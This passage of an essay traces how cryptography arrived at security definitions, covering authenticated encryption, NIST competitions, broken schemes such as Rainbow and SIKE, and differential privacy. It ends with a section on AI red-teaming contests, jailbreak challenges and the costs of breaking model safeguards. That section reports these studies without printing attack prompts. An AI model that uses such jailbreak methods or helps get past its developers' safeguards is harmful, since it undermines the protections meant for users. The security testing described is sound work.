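The third problem was that the definition required fresh random bits for every message, and programmers often failed to supply them. In CBC encryption, which chains blocks in the same way as CBC-MAC, the sender combines the first block of the message with a random starting block. Using a counter instead is unsafe, although people often claimed it would work. An attacker who can predict the next starting block V can test guesses about an earlier message. Suppose an earlier ciphertext block C is the encryption of D ⊕ P, where P is the secret text and D is the ciphertext block before C. To test a guess G, the attacker gets the victim to encrypt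 a message that begins with V ⊕ D ⊕ G. The cipher receives V ⊕ V ⊕ D ⊕ G = D ⊕ G, so the first ciphertext block equals C exactly when G is P.

Between 2000 and 2006, Rogaway and his colleagues redesigned encryption around these mistakes. The result was authenticated encryption with associated data. Encryption takes a key, a nonce, the associated data (such as a header) and the message, and uses no random bits. The nonce only has to be different each time, so a counter is enough. Decryption returns either the message or an indication that the input is invalid.

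In the security game, the adversary interacts with either the real scheme or a fake one and tries to tell which. The fake encrypts by returning random bits of the right length, and it rejects every decryption request. The adversary may not repeat a nonce when encrypting or request the decryption of a ciphertext that encryption returned. If ciphertexts revealed anything about messages, the adversary could tell them from random bits. If it could forge a ciphertext, the real scheme would accept it and the fake would reject it. The adversary's advantage in telling the schemes apart is therefore a single measure of both privacy and authenticity.

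Programmers also repeat nonces by accident, so Rogaway went on to develop definitions that require a scheme to limit the damage when this happens. He concluded that a stronger definition makes a scheme harder to misuse. In 2016 cryptographers still disagreed about how to define some of these stronger goals and how much efficiency a scheme had to give up to meet them.

Rogaway was taught at MIT that the right definitions were waiting to be discovered, and Goldreich still describes cryptography as a science in that sense. Rogaway now thinks that people construct definitions to serve a community, and that another community could have made different ones. The history of shared-key encryption partly supports him. Its inputs and outputs changed because users kept making mistakes, but the central idea of asking whether an adversary can tell two situations apart goes back to 1982, and every redesign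 has kept it.

### Broken protocols and Real World Crypto

Authenticated encryption needed practical demand as well as a definition, and attacks on TLS helped create that demand. TLS 1.0 often used the last ciphertext block of one record as the starting block of the next, so an eavesdropper could see it in advance. In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used the guessing attack described above to recover login cookies from web browsers. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson recovered text from connections by measuring tiny differences in the time a server took to reject altered records. TLS had combined encryption and authentication in an order that required the server to decrypt a record before checking its tag.

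TLS 1.2 had offered authenticated encryption as an option since 2008. TLS 1.3 removed the alternatives in 2018, so programmers no longer have to choose how to combine a cipher with a MAC. It computes each nonce from a count of the records sent and treats the record header as associated data. Rogaway, writing before the standard was final, expected the new design to end the long series of attacks on the part of TLS that encrypts data. The change came eighteen years after the first definition of authenticated encryption, and the attacks probably did more than the proofs to persuade engineers to abandon the older methods.

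Cryptographers can now hear about such problems at the annual Real World Crypto meetings, where academics and the engineers who build and run cryptographic systems gather, mostly for talks about deployed systems and attacks on them. The meetings began in the early 2010s, too late to influence the definitions of key exchange or authenticated encryption. Rogaway had instead learned about engineers' needs from IBM's security architects and at industry standards meetings.

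## Public competitions run by standards bodies

Engineers usually want an approved method that everyone else uses too, so somebody has to choose one. The US government had chosen DES partly in secret, and many people distrusted the standard. When NIST wanted a successor in 1997, it held an open competition. It has since held others for hash functions and for post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Academic cryptographers have also run one.

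### From the call to the standard

The organiser of a contest first publishes a call saying what kind of algorithm it wants and what counts as secure. For the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), NIST asked for a cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. It judged candidates partly on how hard their output was to distinguish from that of a random permutation, the same property theorists use to define a good block cipher.

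NIST was more exact in 2016, when it called for post-quantum schemes. General-purpose encryption had to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. Signatures had to meet the 1984 definition of unforgeability, even against an adversary that requests up to 2⁶⁴ signatures. NIST also set five strength levels by comparison with existing standards. At level 1, breaking a scheme must take at least as much work as finding a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimates would take about 2¹⁴³ logical operations. Levels 3 and 5 use the same comparison for AES's two longer key lengths. Levels 2 and 4 are based on the work needed to find two inputs with the same hash.

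Entrants publish their whole design. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* names the submitters of every current signature candidate and, for most, links to a specification and a file of code. NIST also invites comments there on every candidate and posts them in full. Outsiders then attack the designs for a year or more while the designers correct and adjust them. NIST holds conferences too. Its *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six on post-quantum schemes between 2018 and 2025, and the first two took place alongside academic meetings. At the end of each round, NIST drops some candidates and explains why in a report. It publishes a draft standard for each winner and takes comments before making it final.

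Attacks eliminate many entrants, but the choice among the survivors often depends on more than security. NIST thought all five AES finalists were secure enough. It chose Rijndael for its balance of security, speed and ease of use on different machines, although another finalist, Serpent, seemed to have a larger safety margin.

### Who attacks the entries

Many of the people who attack an entry have helped to design a rival one. In August 1998 Deutsche Telekom presented a cipher called Magenta at the first AES conference, and six people in the audience wrote up an attack on it before the meeting ended. Four of them had helped to design Serpent or Twofish, two rival entries. Their attack needed about 2⁶⁴ steps, which was impractical at the time, but breaking a cipher with a 128-bit key is supposed to take about 2¹²⁸. Magenta did not reach the next round.

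The same thing happened in the current signature contest when Hiroki Furue and Yasuhiko Ikematsu, two designers of the candidate QR-UOV, found a better attack on the related candidate UOV. According to *History*, a log of such attacks kept by the security company PQShield, breaking UOV's level 3 version now takes an estimated 2¹⁸² operations, below NIST's target of about 2²⁰⁷ for that level.

An attacker may also get a paper, a conference talk and sometimes a job offer. NIST pays no prizes and relies on appeals. For example, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) asked people to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and proofs. NIST's own mathematicians also attack entries. Two of them, Ray Perlner and Daniel Smith-Tone, improved an attack on the signature scheme Rainbow in 2020.

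An international contest also brings in people whom American theorists seldom met. Rogaway observes that attacking shared-key ciphers never really caught on among US academics but flourished in Europe, Israel and Japan. NIST's slides for *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025) list 28 countries for the contest for additional signature schemes, including Senegal, Malaysia and Mexico.

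AI systems have made the first attacks on entries much faster. China began publishing the entries to its own contest, the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program, in September 2026. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) counts 104 public findings in three days. An AI-assisted search found bugs in the entrants' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs outright the next day.

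### The main contests and their results

| Contest | Call | Entries accepted | Later rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, block cipher | 1997 | 15 | 5 in 1999 | Rijndael chosen in 2000, standard in 2001 |
| SHA-3, hash function | 2007 | 51 | 14 in 2009, 5 in 2010 | Keccak chosen in 2012, standard in 2015 |
| CAESAR, authenticated encryption | 2013 | 57 | 15 left in 2016, 7 in 2018 | Six schemes recommended in 2019 |
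| Post-quantum encryption and signatures | 2016 | 69 | 26 in 2019, 15 in 2020 | Four schemes chosen in 2022 and a fifth in 2025 |
| Extra post-quantum signatures | 2022 | 40 | 14 in 2024, 9 in May 2026 | Eight still competing |

NIST started the SHA-3 contest after Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues found serious weaknesses in the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. CAESAR is the exception in the table because a committee of academics ran it, and they could recommend schemes but not make them standards. One of its winners, Ascon, became a US standard only after it also won a NIST contest for cryptography on small devices.

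In August 2024 NIST published the first three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page last updated in June 2026, lists the standard for the fourth scheme, Falcon, as still in development four years after NIST chose it. In March 2025 NIST added HQC as a backup for ML-KEM because HQC relies on error-correcting codes rather than lattices. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reports that NIST expected at the time to have a draft of the HQC standard within about a year, but still listed the standard as under development in October 2026.

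NIST started the additional signature contest mainly because it wanted alternatives to lattice-based schemes. SLH-DSA is one, but its signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long, while those of the lattice-based ML-DSA are at most 4,627 bytes. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) estimates that the third round will last about two years, so no winner is likely before 2028.

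### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, which Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists in the main post-quantum contest. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, which are hard to solve without knowing their hidden structure. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM posted *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His program recovered the secret key for the second round's level 1 version in 53 hours on average.

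That version has 64 equations in 96 unknowns, each of which can take 16 values. In Beullens's attack, the attacker picks a random vector and uses it to derive 64 linear equations, which are easy to solve. About once in 16 tries, some vector from the hidden structure satisfies all of them. The attacker can then search for that vector using roughly a third as many unknowns, and after finding it can quickly recover the rest of the key.

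Rainbow is a more elaborate form of UOV, which dates from 1999. Its designers could have used larger keys, but it would then have had little advantage over UOV. NIST dropped Rainbow in July 2022.

SIKE lasted longer in the competition. It was a key agreement method based on a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011, and people liked it for its very short keys. NIST made it an alternate candidate in 2020 and on 5 July 2022 moved it into a fourth round for more study. Twenty-five days later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a level 1 key in about an hour on a single processor core and a level 5 key in less than a day. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller version, and the attack did so in about six minutes.

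The secret in SIKE is a path of small steps from one elliptic curve to another. Finding a path between two given curves still seems to be hard. But SIKE's users also had to publish where the path sends certain points, since the other party needs them to compute the shared key. Castryck and Decru used these points to test guesses about part of the path, using a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997. In the level 1 version, the path they were looking for had 137 steps with about three choices at each, which gives roughly 10⁶⁵ possible paths. An attacker who can check the choices more or less one at a time needs only a few hundred tests.

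Other researchers rewrote the program within days and cut the running time to minutes. By mid-August, Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale in one paper and Damien Robert in another had extended the attack to cases it hadn't covered. SIKE's designers announced that nobody should use it. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, but they combined it with a conventional method, so those connections did not depend on SIKE alone.

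The designers and their attackers have since begun working together. NIST lists Beullens as a submitter of UOV, along with Ding and Schmidt. De Feo, Maino and Robert all work on SQIsign, another signature candidate. SQIsign doesn't publish the points that made the attack on SIKE possible, and it uses the mathematics of that attack to run faster.

### How much survival proves

Rainbow had been public for seventeen years and SIKE's protocol for eleven when they were broken on ordinary computers. Both were among the fifteen schemes that NIST kept in 2020 after two rounds of attacks, so at least two of the fifteen were broken within about two years. Fifteen is a small sample, but it suggests that a scheme's security is still in considerable doubt after two rounds.

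The number of years a scheme has been public is a poor measure of scrutiny, because few of the people studying it may have the relevant knowledge. Kani's theorem was older than SIKE's protocol, but hardly anyone who worked on the protocol knew it. A scheme's history of partial attacks is more informative. In 2017 Christophe Petit had used the points that SIKE's protocol publishes to break some variants of it, and Beullens had already weakened Rainbow in 2020. A scheme whose best attack keeps improving is a riskier choice than one whose best attack has barely changed in ten years.

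Neither break was a failure of the security definitions. SIKE was proven to meet the chosen-ciphertext definition if a particular problem about curves was hard, and that problem turned out to be easy. The contest is meant to expose weak schemes before NIST standardises them, and it did so in both cases, though Beullens published his attack only four months before NIST announced its choices.

HAWK repeated the pattern in 2026. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a slide deck, quotes NIST as advancing it in May because it performed well and needed only whole-number arithmetic. Eleven weeks later Anthropic published its attack, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the following day. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team had attacked it by a different route with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two independent attacks in one summer,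 after two years without a serious one, suggest that the earlier scrutiny had been less thorough than it appeared.

A scheme's survival would be better evidence of its security if people reported their failed attempts to break it. Such attempts are rarely published, so outsiders can't tell whether fifty people tried or nobody did. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends that AI companies report what they tried, which systems they couldn't break, and how much effort they spent on each. An AI company can keep such records far more easily than a scattered group of professors can.

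### Definitions older than the contests

NIST could name security definitions in its calls because academics had already agreed on them. Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff had defined the random-permutation test for block ciphers in the 1980s, and Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway had adapted it to ciphers of fixed size three years before the AES call. Authenticated encryption had a definition thirteen years before the CAESAR competition, and the definition for signatures was 32 years old by NIST's 2016 call. NIST's predecessor had no such definition to use when it asked for a cipher in 1973.

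The contests still mattered because they made people design schemes to meet the definitions. Most post-quantum encryption methods in their basic form resist only chosen-plaintext attacks. To meet NIST's requirement, entrants added a conversion that Eiichiro Fujisaki and Tatsuaki Okamoto had published in 1999. The receiver decrypts a ciphertext, encrypts the result again in the same way, and rejects the ciphertext if the two don't match. ML-KEM runs this check every time two computers use it to agree on a key. Without the requirement, some designers would probably have left the check out to save time, as designers of practical systems had often done before.

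CAESAR is the best evidence that contests can do more than enforce definitions. Its organisers allowed a scheme to lose all security if a user repeated a nonce, but entrants could promise more. Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton had defined full resistance to repeated nonces in 2006. A scheme with full resistance has to read the whole message before it outputs anything, which is awkward for long messages or small devices. Several entrants therefore adopted a weaker definition from 2012, meant for schemes that encrypt in a single pass.

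In 2015, in the middle of the contest, Viet Tung Hoang, Reza Reyhanitabar, Rogaway and Damian Vizár showed how little the weaker definition guaranteed. Suppose a scheme works on 16-byte blocks and outputs each encrypted block before reading the next. An attacker can choose the start of a message, the victim adds a secret such as a login cookie, and the nonce never changes. The attack goes as follows:

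1. The attacker supplies 15 known bytes, so the first block contains those bytes and the first byte of the secret. The attacker notes the first block of ciphertext.
2. The attacker asks for encryptions of the same 15 bytes followed by each of the 256 possible values of the next byte. The one whose first ciphertext block matches reveals the secret byte.
3. The attacker repeats this with 14 known bytes and the byte just found, and so on.

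An attacker can recover a 16-byte cookie with at most 16 × 257 = 4,112 encryptions, while guessing it outright could take 2¹²⁸ attempts. A scheme can meet the 2012 definition perfectly and still be open to this attack. Hoang and his co-authors proposed a new definition and advised against promising too much for any one-pass scheme.

So the contest did lead to a new definition, and Rogaway still described the matter as contentious a year later. But the idea of resisting repeated nonces and the definition that failed both came before CAESAR. The contest gave many designers a reason to use that definition at the same time, which made its weakness important enough to write about. In 2019 the committee's first choice for users who want extra protection was Deoxys-II, a scheme designed to meet the 2006 goal.

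### Time, trust and missing requirements

Contests are slow. AES took almost five years from announcement to standard, and SHA-3 and the first post-quantum standards each took nearly eight. Much of that time is useful, since SIKE, which was broken in 2022, would have looked secure a year earlier. But people keep using the old methods in the meantime, and attackers with AI systems now take days to find flaws that used to take a whole contest round.

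Everyone also has to trust the organiser. After choosing Keccak, NIST proposed in 2013 to standardise a faster version with less resistance to attacks that find an input producing a given hash. Keccak's designers thought the change was sound. But the plan drew attention just as newspapers were reporting on the NSA's sabotage of Dual EC, and NIST restored the original strength. The open contest didn't prevent suspicion, because NIST proposed the change after the public rounds were over.

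Secret attacks create a similar difficulty. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Cryptographers can check the published lattice papers for themselves, but they can't check the attacks that AI companies are withholding.

A contest also tests mainly what the organiser asked for. The standard security game for signatures doesn't cover an attacker who creates a new public key that makes someone else's signature appear to be the attacker's own. HAWK's designers claimed that their scheme prevented this and similar attacks without any additions. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted the claim, pointing out that the verification program hardly checked whether public keys were sensible. John Mattsson, replying on the mailing list to NIST's *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates*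 (2024), urged the agency to prefer signature schemes that offer more security than the required definition.

A security definition for a single scheme doesn't specify how different a competition's winners should be from one another. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on module lattices, so one good attack could damage both. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more systems based on diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. According to Bureaucracy Times, NIST has no current plans for another key-exchange backup after HQC.

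## Whether these conditions caused the progress

Cryptographers had written most of their definitions before they held competitions to enforce them, so the competitions can't explain where those definitions came from. The order of events is weaker evidence about the other conditions, because most of them appeared within a few years of one another. Cryptographers disagree about how much their community's habits mattered.

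### Discovered or constructed

Rogaway describes two views of why a field is the way it is. On the realist view, physicists arrived at quarks because quarks exist, and alien physicists would have arrived at something similar. If good definitions are like quarks, a community with other teachers, meetings and funders would eventually have found the same ones, and institutions mainly affected how soon that happened. On the constructionist view, which Rogaway defended in a 2009 Eurocrypt talk, the community's tastes and assumptions determine what cryptographers define and how they define it.

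Rogaway uses Goldreich's essay answering Koblitz and Menezes as his example of realism. The label fits only loosely, since Goldreich was defending proofs and never calls himself a realist. He does write that a definition starts from "a natural security concern", and that a discipline should choose its methods by its "intrinsic logic". But he also accepts that researchers study whatever they like, that whole communities make mistakes, and that a field's most basic concepts get their status from intuition.

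Rogaway and the realist can therefore both accept that a neglected problem gets its definition late. To refute the realist, Rogaway has to show that the community's habits changed the content of the definition, not just its timing.

### Two late definitions

Rogaway blames theorists' lack of interest for the fifteen-year wait for a definition of shared-key encryption, but some of the work had been done by then. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) acknowledges that Michael Luby had already adapted some of Goldwasser and Micali's ideas to shared keys, and that Goldreich had said the shared-key case could be handled similarly. The paper adds a feature that was missing, which is that the adversary can ask for encryptions. The definition needs this because someone attacking a shared-key scheme can't encrypt messages without the key.

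Cryptographers had known how to do this since 1984, when the definition of secure signatures let the adversary ask for signatures. The technique was available for thirteen years, which supports Rogaway's explanation of the delay. But the definition that then appeared used the same central idea as the 1982 definition, as a realist would expect.

Authenticated encryption waited until 2000, mainly because almost nobody noticed that it needed a definition of its own. Bellare and Namprempre (2000), in *Authenticated Encryption*, examined three ways to combine encryption with a tag that reveals tampering:

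- The sender encrypts the message and attaches a tag computed from the unencrypted message. The tag may reveal something about the message, because the definition of a tag doesn't require it to hide anything.
- The sender computes the tag first and encrypts the message and tag together. If decryption ignores some bit of the ciphertext, an attacker can flip that bit, and the receiver will accept a ciphertext that the sender never produced.
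- The sender encrypts first and computes the tag from the ciphertext. This is secure whenever the encryption hides messages and nobody can produce a new valid tag.

None of this required new mathematics. Rogaway thinks the modern version of the definition could have come ten or twenty years earlier if theorists had looked at what engineers were already trying to do. Twenty years is a high estimate, because it would put the definition at about the same date as Goldwasser and Micali's first one. Once people noticed the problem, Jonathan Katz and Moti Yung published a definition in the same year as Bellare and his co-authors. This simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence for the realist view than usual, because the two groups read the same papers and went to the same conferences.

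### How far habits changed the content

Rogaway's better evidence is about the content of the definitions. The 1997 definition required random bits and covered only privacy. He says he and his co-authors made neither choice consciously, because they saw no alternative. He now calls the belief that encryption must be random "pure construction".

That goes too far. Without some variation in the encryption, an eavesdropper could see when the sender repeated a message, whatever cryptographers preferred. They could choose only whether the variation came from random bits or from a nonce.

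His stronger example is hash functions. SHA-1 shortens any input to 160 bits, and cryptographers want it to be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. There are twice as many 161-bit inputs as outputs, so collisions must exist, and a very short program that prints one must exist too. Therefore, no hash function can meet a definition that forbids every efficient collision-finding algorithm.

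In 1987 Ivan Damgård concluded that theorists had to consider a large family of hash functions and pick one at random with a public key, since a short program can't contain a collision for every member. As a student, Rogaway thought this was beyond dispute, although SHA-1 has no such key. In 2006 he pointed out that theorists could keep a single function if their theorems gave an explicit procedure for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision. The need for families had come partly from how theorists usually wrote theorems.

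### The realist reply

Realists can point out that very different definitions have turned out to be equivalent, which would be a strange coincidence if taste alone had produced them. Goldwasser and Micali gave two definitions of secure public-key encryption. Yao added a third, based on information theory, under which encryption is secure if seeing the ciphertext doesn't let anyone describe the message in fewer bits. Sloan proved the three equivalent in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986), as did Micali, Rackoff and Sloan in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems* (1987).

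The equivalence of the three definitions is less impressive than it looks. Yao had been at Berkeley with Goldwasser and Micali, so the definitions weren't fully independent, and Bellare and colleagues note that the equivalence holds for "appropriate versions" of them.

Equivalence also depends on how one measures security. Bellare and colleagues compared four definitions for shared-key encryption that are equivalent by the asymptotic standard. One is the usual game with two messages and a single ciphertext. In another, the adversary submits q pairs of messages and receives the encryption of either every left-hand message or every right-hand one. If no adversary can get an advantage above ε in the first game, the proof shows only that none can get more than qε in the second, and they showed that no proof can do better in general. With a million pairs, a guarantee of one in a trillion becomes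 one in a million, a difference that would matter to a bank.

So the equivalences are good evidence that indistinguishability is more than one research community's preference, but weaker evidence that the details of its definitions had to be as they are.

### Researchers who worked apart

The researchers who used BAN logic to study login protocols are the nearest thing to a second community. *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (Abadi and Rogaway, 2000) describes two rigorous approaches that developed mostly separately. In the formal approach, which includes BAN logic, an encrypted message is a symbol, and an eavesdropper without the key cannot tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1. The computational approach, which Goldwasser, Micali and others began, treats messages as strings of bits and adversaries as efficient algorithms.

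Abadi and Rogaway proved that if two expressions look the same in the formal approach, the corresponding bit strings are also indistinguishable, provided the encryption is strong enough. The encryption has to hide the length of a message and whether two ciphertexts share a key. The theorem excludes keys that encrypt themselves, directly or through a cycle of other keys, which formal researchers usually allowed without comment. The two approaches had developed separately for nearly twenty years, so their close agreement gives the realist's view some support.

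The separation supports Rogaway's view. It arose even though the two sides had early ties. Yao helped found both approaches, and his paper with Danny Dolev started much of the formal work. Richard Kemmerer, who helped start the CRYPTO conference, and Michael Merritt, who attended the first one, also worked on the formal side. According to Rogaway, theorists came to feel that a paper that models encryption instead of defining it isn't real cryptography and doesn't belong at their conferences. Both groups stayed rigorous but didn't share a standard, which suggests that common venues matter more for agreement than for rigour.

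Rogaway also writes that theoretical computer science shaped American cryptography, while combinatorics, coding theory and electrical engineering had more influence in Europe. He attributes the difference partly to funding agencies. This shows that local traditions affect which problems people choose, but not that they produce rival definitions. In 2001 Ran Canetti in the United States and Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner in Europe published general frameworks for protocols that differed in detail but shared the central idea of comparing a protocol with an ideal version of its task.

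### Whether the goals were easy to define

Perhaps cryptographers succeeded mainly because they had easy goals. An encryption scheme consists of a few operations that take in and return strings of bits. The adversary either names the right message or doesn't, so everyone can see whether the attack succeeded. Cryptographers also designed the schemes, so they could choose mathematics they understood.

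Security was harder to define for larger systems. In his 2010 blog post *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Richard Lipton recalls a colleague whose formula was supposed to mean that his operating system had no leaks. Lipton showed him a short proof that every function satisfied the formula, so satisfying it didn't show that the system was free of leaks. The colleague wasn't embarrassed and said they would have to find another formula to prove.

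Complicated goals caused trouble within cryptography too. Rogaway told Con Diaz that he and Micali never found a fully satisfactory definition for several people computing a joint result from secret inputs, and that he still doesn't consider the problem properly resolved. In 2004 he wrote of a "crisis of complexity", in which he no longer found definitions and proofs for ambitious protocols convincing.

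Having security goals that were easy to define probably explains part of cryptography's success, but not its timing. Security for shared-key encryption was about as easy to define as security for public-key encryption, yet it wasn't defined until 1997.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a harder test, because its goal was vague and came from outside cryptography. Statistical offices wanted to publish facts about a population without exposing anyone in it. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough questions about a database can reconstruct nearly all of it. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith, most of whom had worked in cryptography, presented a definition at the Theory of Cryptography Conference.

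Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised method M for publishing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

An old survey technique meets this definition. Each person tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer yes or no according to the result. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

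As in cryptography, the definition involves an observer who tries to tell two situations apart. But it puts no limit on the observer's computing power, so its designers borrowed the explicit adversary without needing complexity theory.

They also had to narrow the goal. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had asked that a publication reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. Dwork showed that no useful publication can achieve this. If somebody knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the national average, publishing the average reveals her height to them, even if she isn't in the data. Differential privacy guarantees only that including a person's record makes little difference to the result.

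The definition of differential privacy spread quickly. The US Census Bureau used a variant for a map of commuting in 2008, Google built a version into its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple adopted it in 2016. The bureau then applied differential privacy to the 2020 census.

People still disagree about how large ε may be. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues found that Apple's system allowed a total ε of up to 16 a day, which permits a ratio of about nine million. The bureau chose 19.61 for the census figures used to draw voting districts, which permits a ratio of about 330 million under a slightly relaxed form of the definition. These ratios are worst-case limits, not estimates of actual harm, but limits that high guarantee very little privacy. Some demographers made the opposite complaint, that the added noise would spoil figures for small places and that the threat to privacy was exaggerated.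 Alabama sued over the added noise in 2021 but failed to get an injunction.

Differential privacy is therefore evidence against the idea that researchers can define only goals with an obvious loser. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because its designers had trained in cryptography, kept the field's habit of attacking schemes and used one of its conferences.

### Ranking the conditions

That makes cryptography and differential privacy closer to one case than two. Nobody has a sample of similar fields that differ in whether they had open publication or small conferences. The surviving accounts also come mostly from people whose definitions were adopted. Rogaway draws much of his evidence for constructionism from his own career, in which he noticed problems that others had missed.

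Comparing groups within cryptography gives a little evidence about cause, because some groups had only some of the conditions. The intelligence agencies had money and skilled codebreakers but published nothing, and nobody outside them knows of any security definitions they wrote. Engineers who used shared-key ciphers had practical demand and many attacks for about twenty years before theorists took an interest.

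| Condition | Likely role | Main evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to limit the adversary's computation | Necessary for encryption with short keys | Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs a key as long as the message | Differential privacy needed no such limit |
| Open publication | Necessary for wide agreement | People can't adopt a definition they haven't seen | Agencies may have agreed on definitions in secret |
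| Teaching that valued definitions | Possibly necessary | Kerberos and shared-key encryption lacked full definitions until people with this training studied them | Others might have written them later |
| Credit for attacks | Gave speed | Lipton's attack on mental poker raised the question behind the first definition | Zero knowledge began without an attack |
| A small community with shared meetings | Gave speed, mainly in reaching agreement | Researchers who met separately kept separate standards | The same community neglected shared-key encryption |
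| Practical demand | Gave speed and changed the content | Engineers' problems led to the definitions of key exchange and authenticated encryption | The 1982 definition grew out of a card game |
| Shared rules for proofs | Mostly a consequence | Referees began to insist on proofs in the late 1990s | The rules made agreed definitions harder to ignore |
| Textbooks and competitions | Mostly a consequence | Most came after the definitions they used | CAESAR exposed a weak definition and prompted a new one |

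Only the first row rests on a theorem. The rest depend on dates and on comparisons among a few groups, and several of them would change if the NSA or GCHQ released an old security definition from its files.

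## Attackers, adversary models and formal language in alignment research

AI researchers have adopted cryptography's practice of attacking systems more fully than any of its other practices. AI companies pay outsiders to break their models, and offer far more than the $100 Merkle offered for breaking his knapsack cryptosystem. But attacks led to definitions in cryptography because people could write down who the attacker was and what counted as a successful attack. Alignment researchers disagree about who the attacker is and are still looking for a formal language to describe what counts as success.

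### Prizes for breaking AI models

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Contestants try to make AI models break their developers' rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in one contest almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in another, which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored, 464 people held 271,588 conversations with models and succeeded 8,648 times. Both success rates are a little over 3 per cent, but attackers can try more than once. In the first contest, ten queries were enough to make most models commit nearly all the targeted violations.

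In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest red teaming contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The best attacker on its original platform was a Melbourne lawyer. But the company's chief executive says in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

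A contest needs a rule for deciding who has won. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-month trial in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an attack as "universal" only if the model answered all ten in detail, and no participant found one. A public challenge with eight levels and 339 participants followed in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams won a total of $55,000 and one of them passed every level with a single universal attack.

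Anthropic's rule resembles the winning condition in a security game, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a detailed answer. The test also has only ten questions, so a model that withstands them all might fail on an eleventh. Bellare and Rogaway made the same complaint about protocols that resisted every listed attack.

The research group FAR.AI instead measures safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably breaking each of four leading models. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal attack on them that would cost less than about $14,000. This is a little like concrete security, which also ties a guarantee to an amount of effort. But FAR.AI's figure covers only the attacks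 its testers thought of, whereas the bound for CBC-MAC covers every attack within stated limits on the attacker's resources.

Attackers can therefore earn money and some reputation, but they often can't publish. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe confidentiality agreements that suppress findings, reporting channels that differ from company to company, and doubts about whether the law protects people who test models without permission. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported such attacks himself and Gleave leads FAR.AI. Companies also keep their own attacks private. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, OpenAI built an AI system called GPT-Red to attack its models and used it to strengthen GPT-5.6, but considered it too effective to release.

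This secrecy is reasonable, because publishing an attack on a model that millions of people use could cause harm the same day. Lipton's attack on mental poker threatened only a card game, but it could not have led to a definition if he had kept it secret.

### Definitions or patches

The longest record of attack and repair in machine learning concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. For images, researchers had a precise definition early on. Let f be the classifier, x an image that it labels correctly, and x′ the altered image, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. In a common version, the adversary wins if

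|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i, and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

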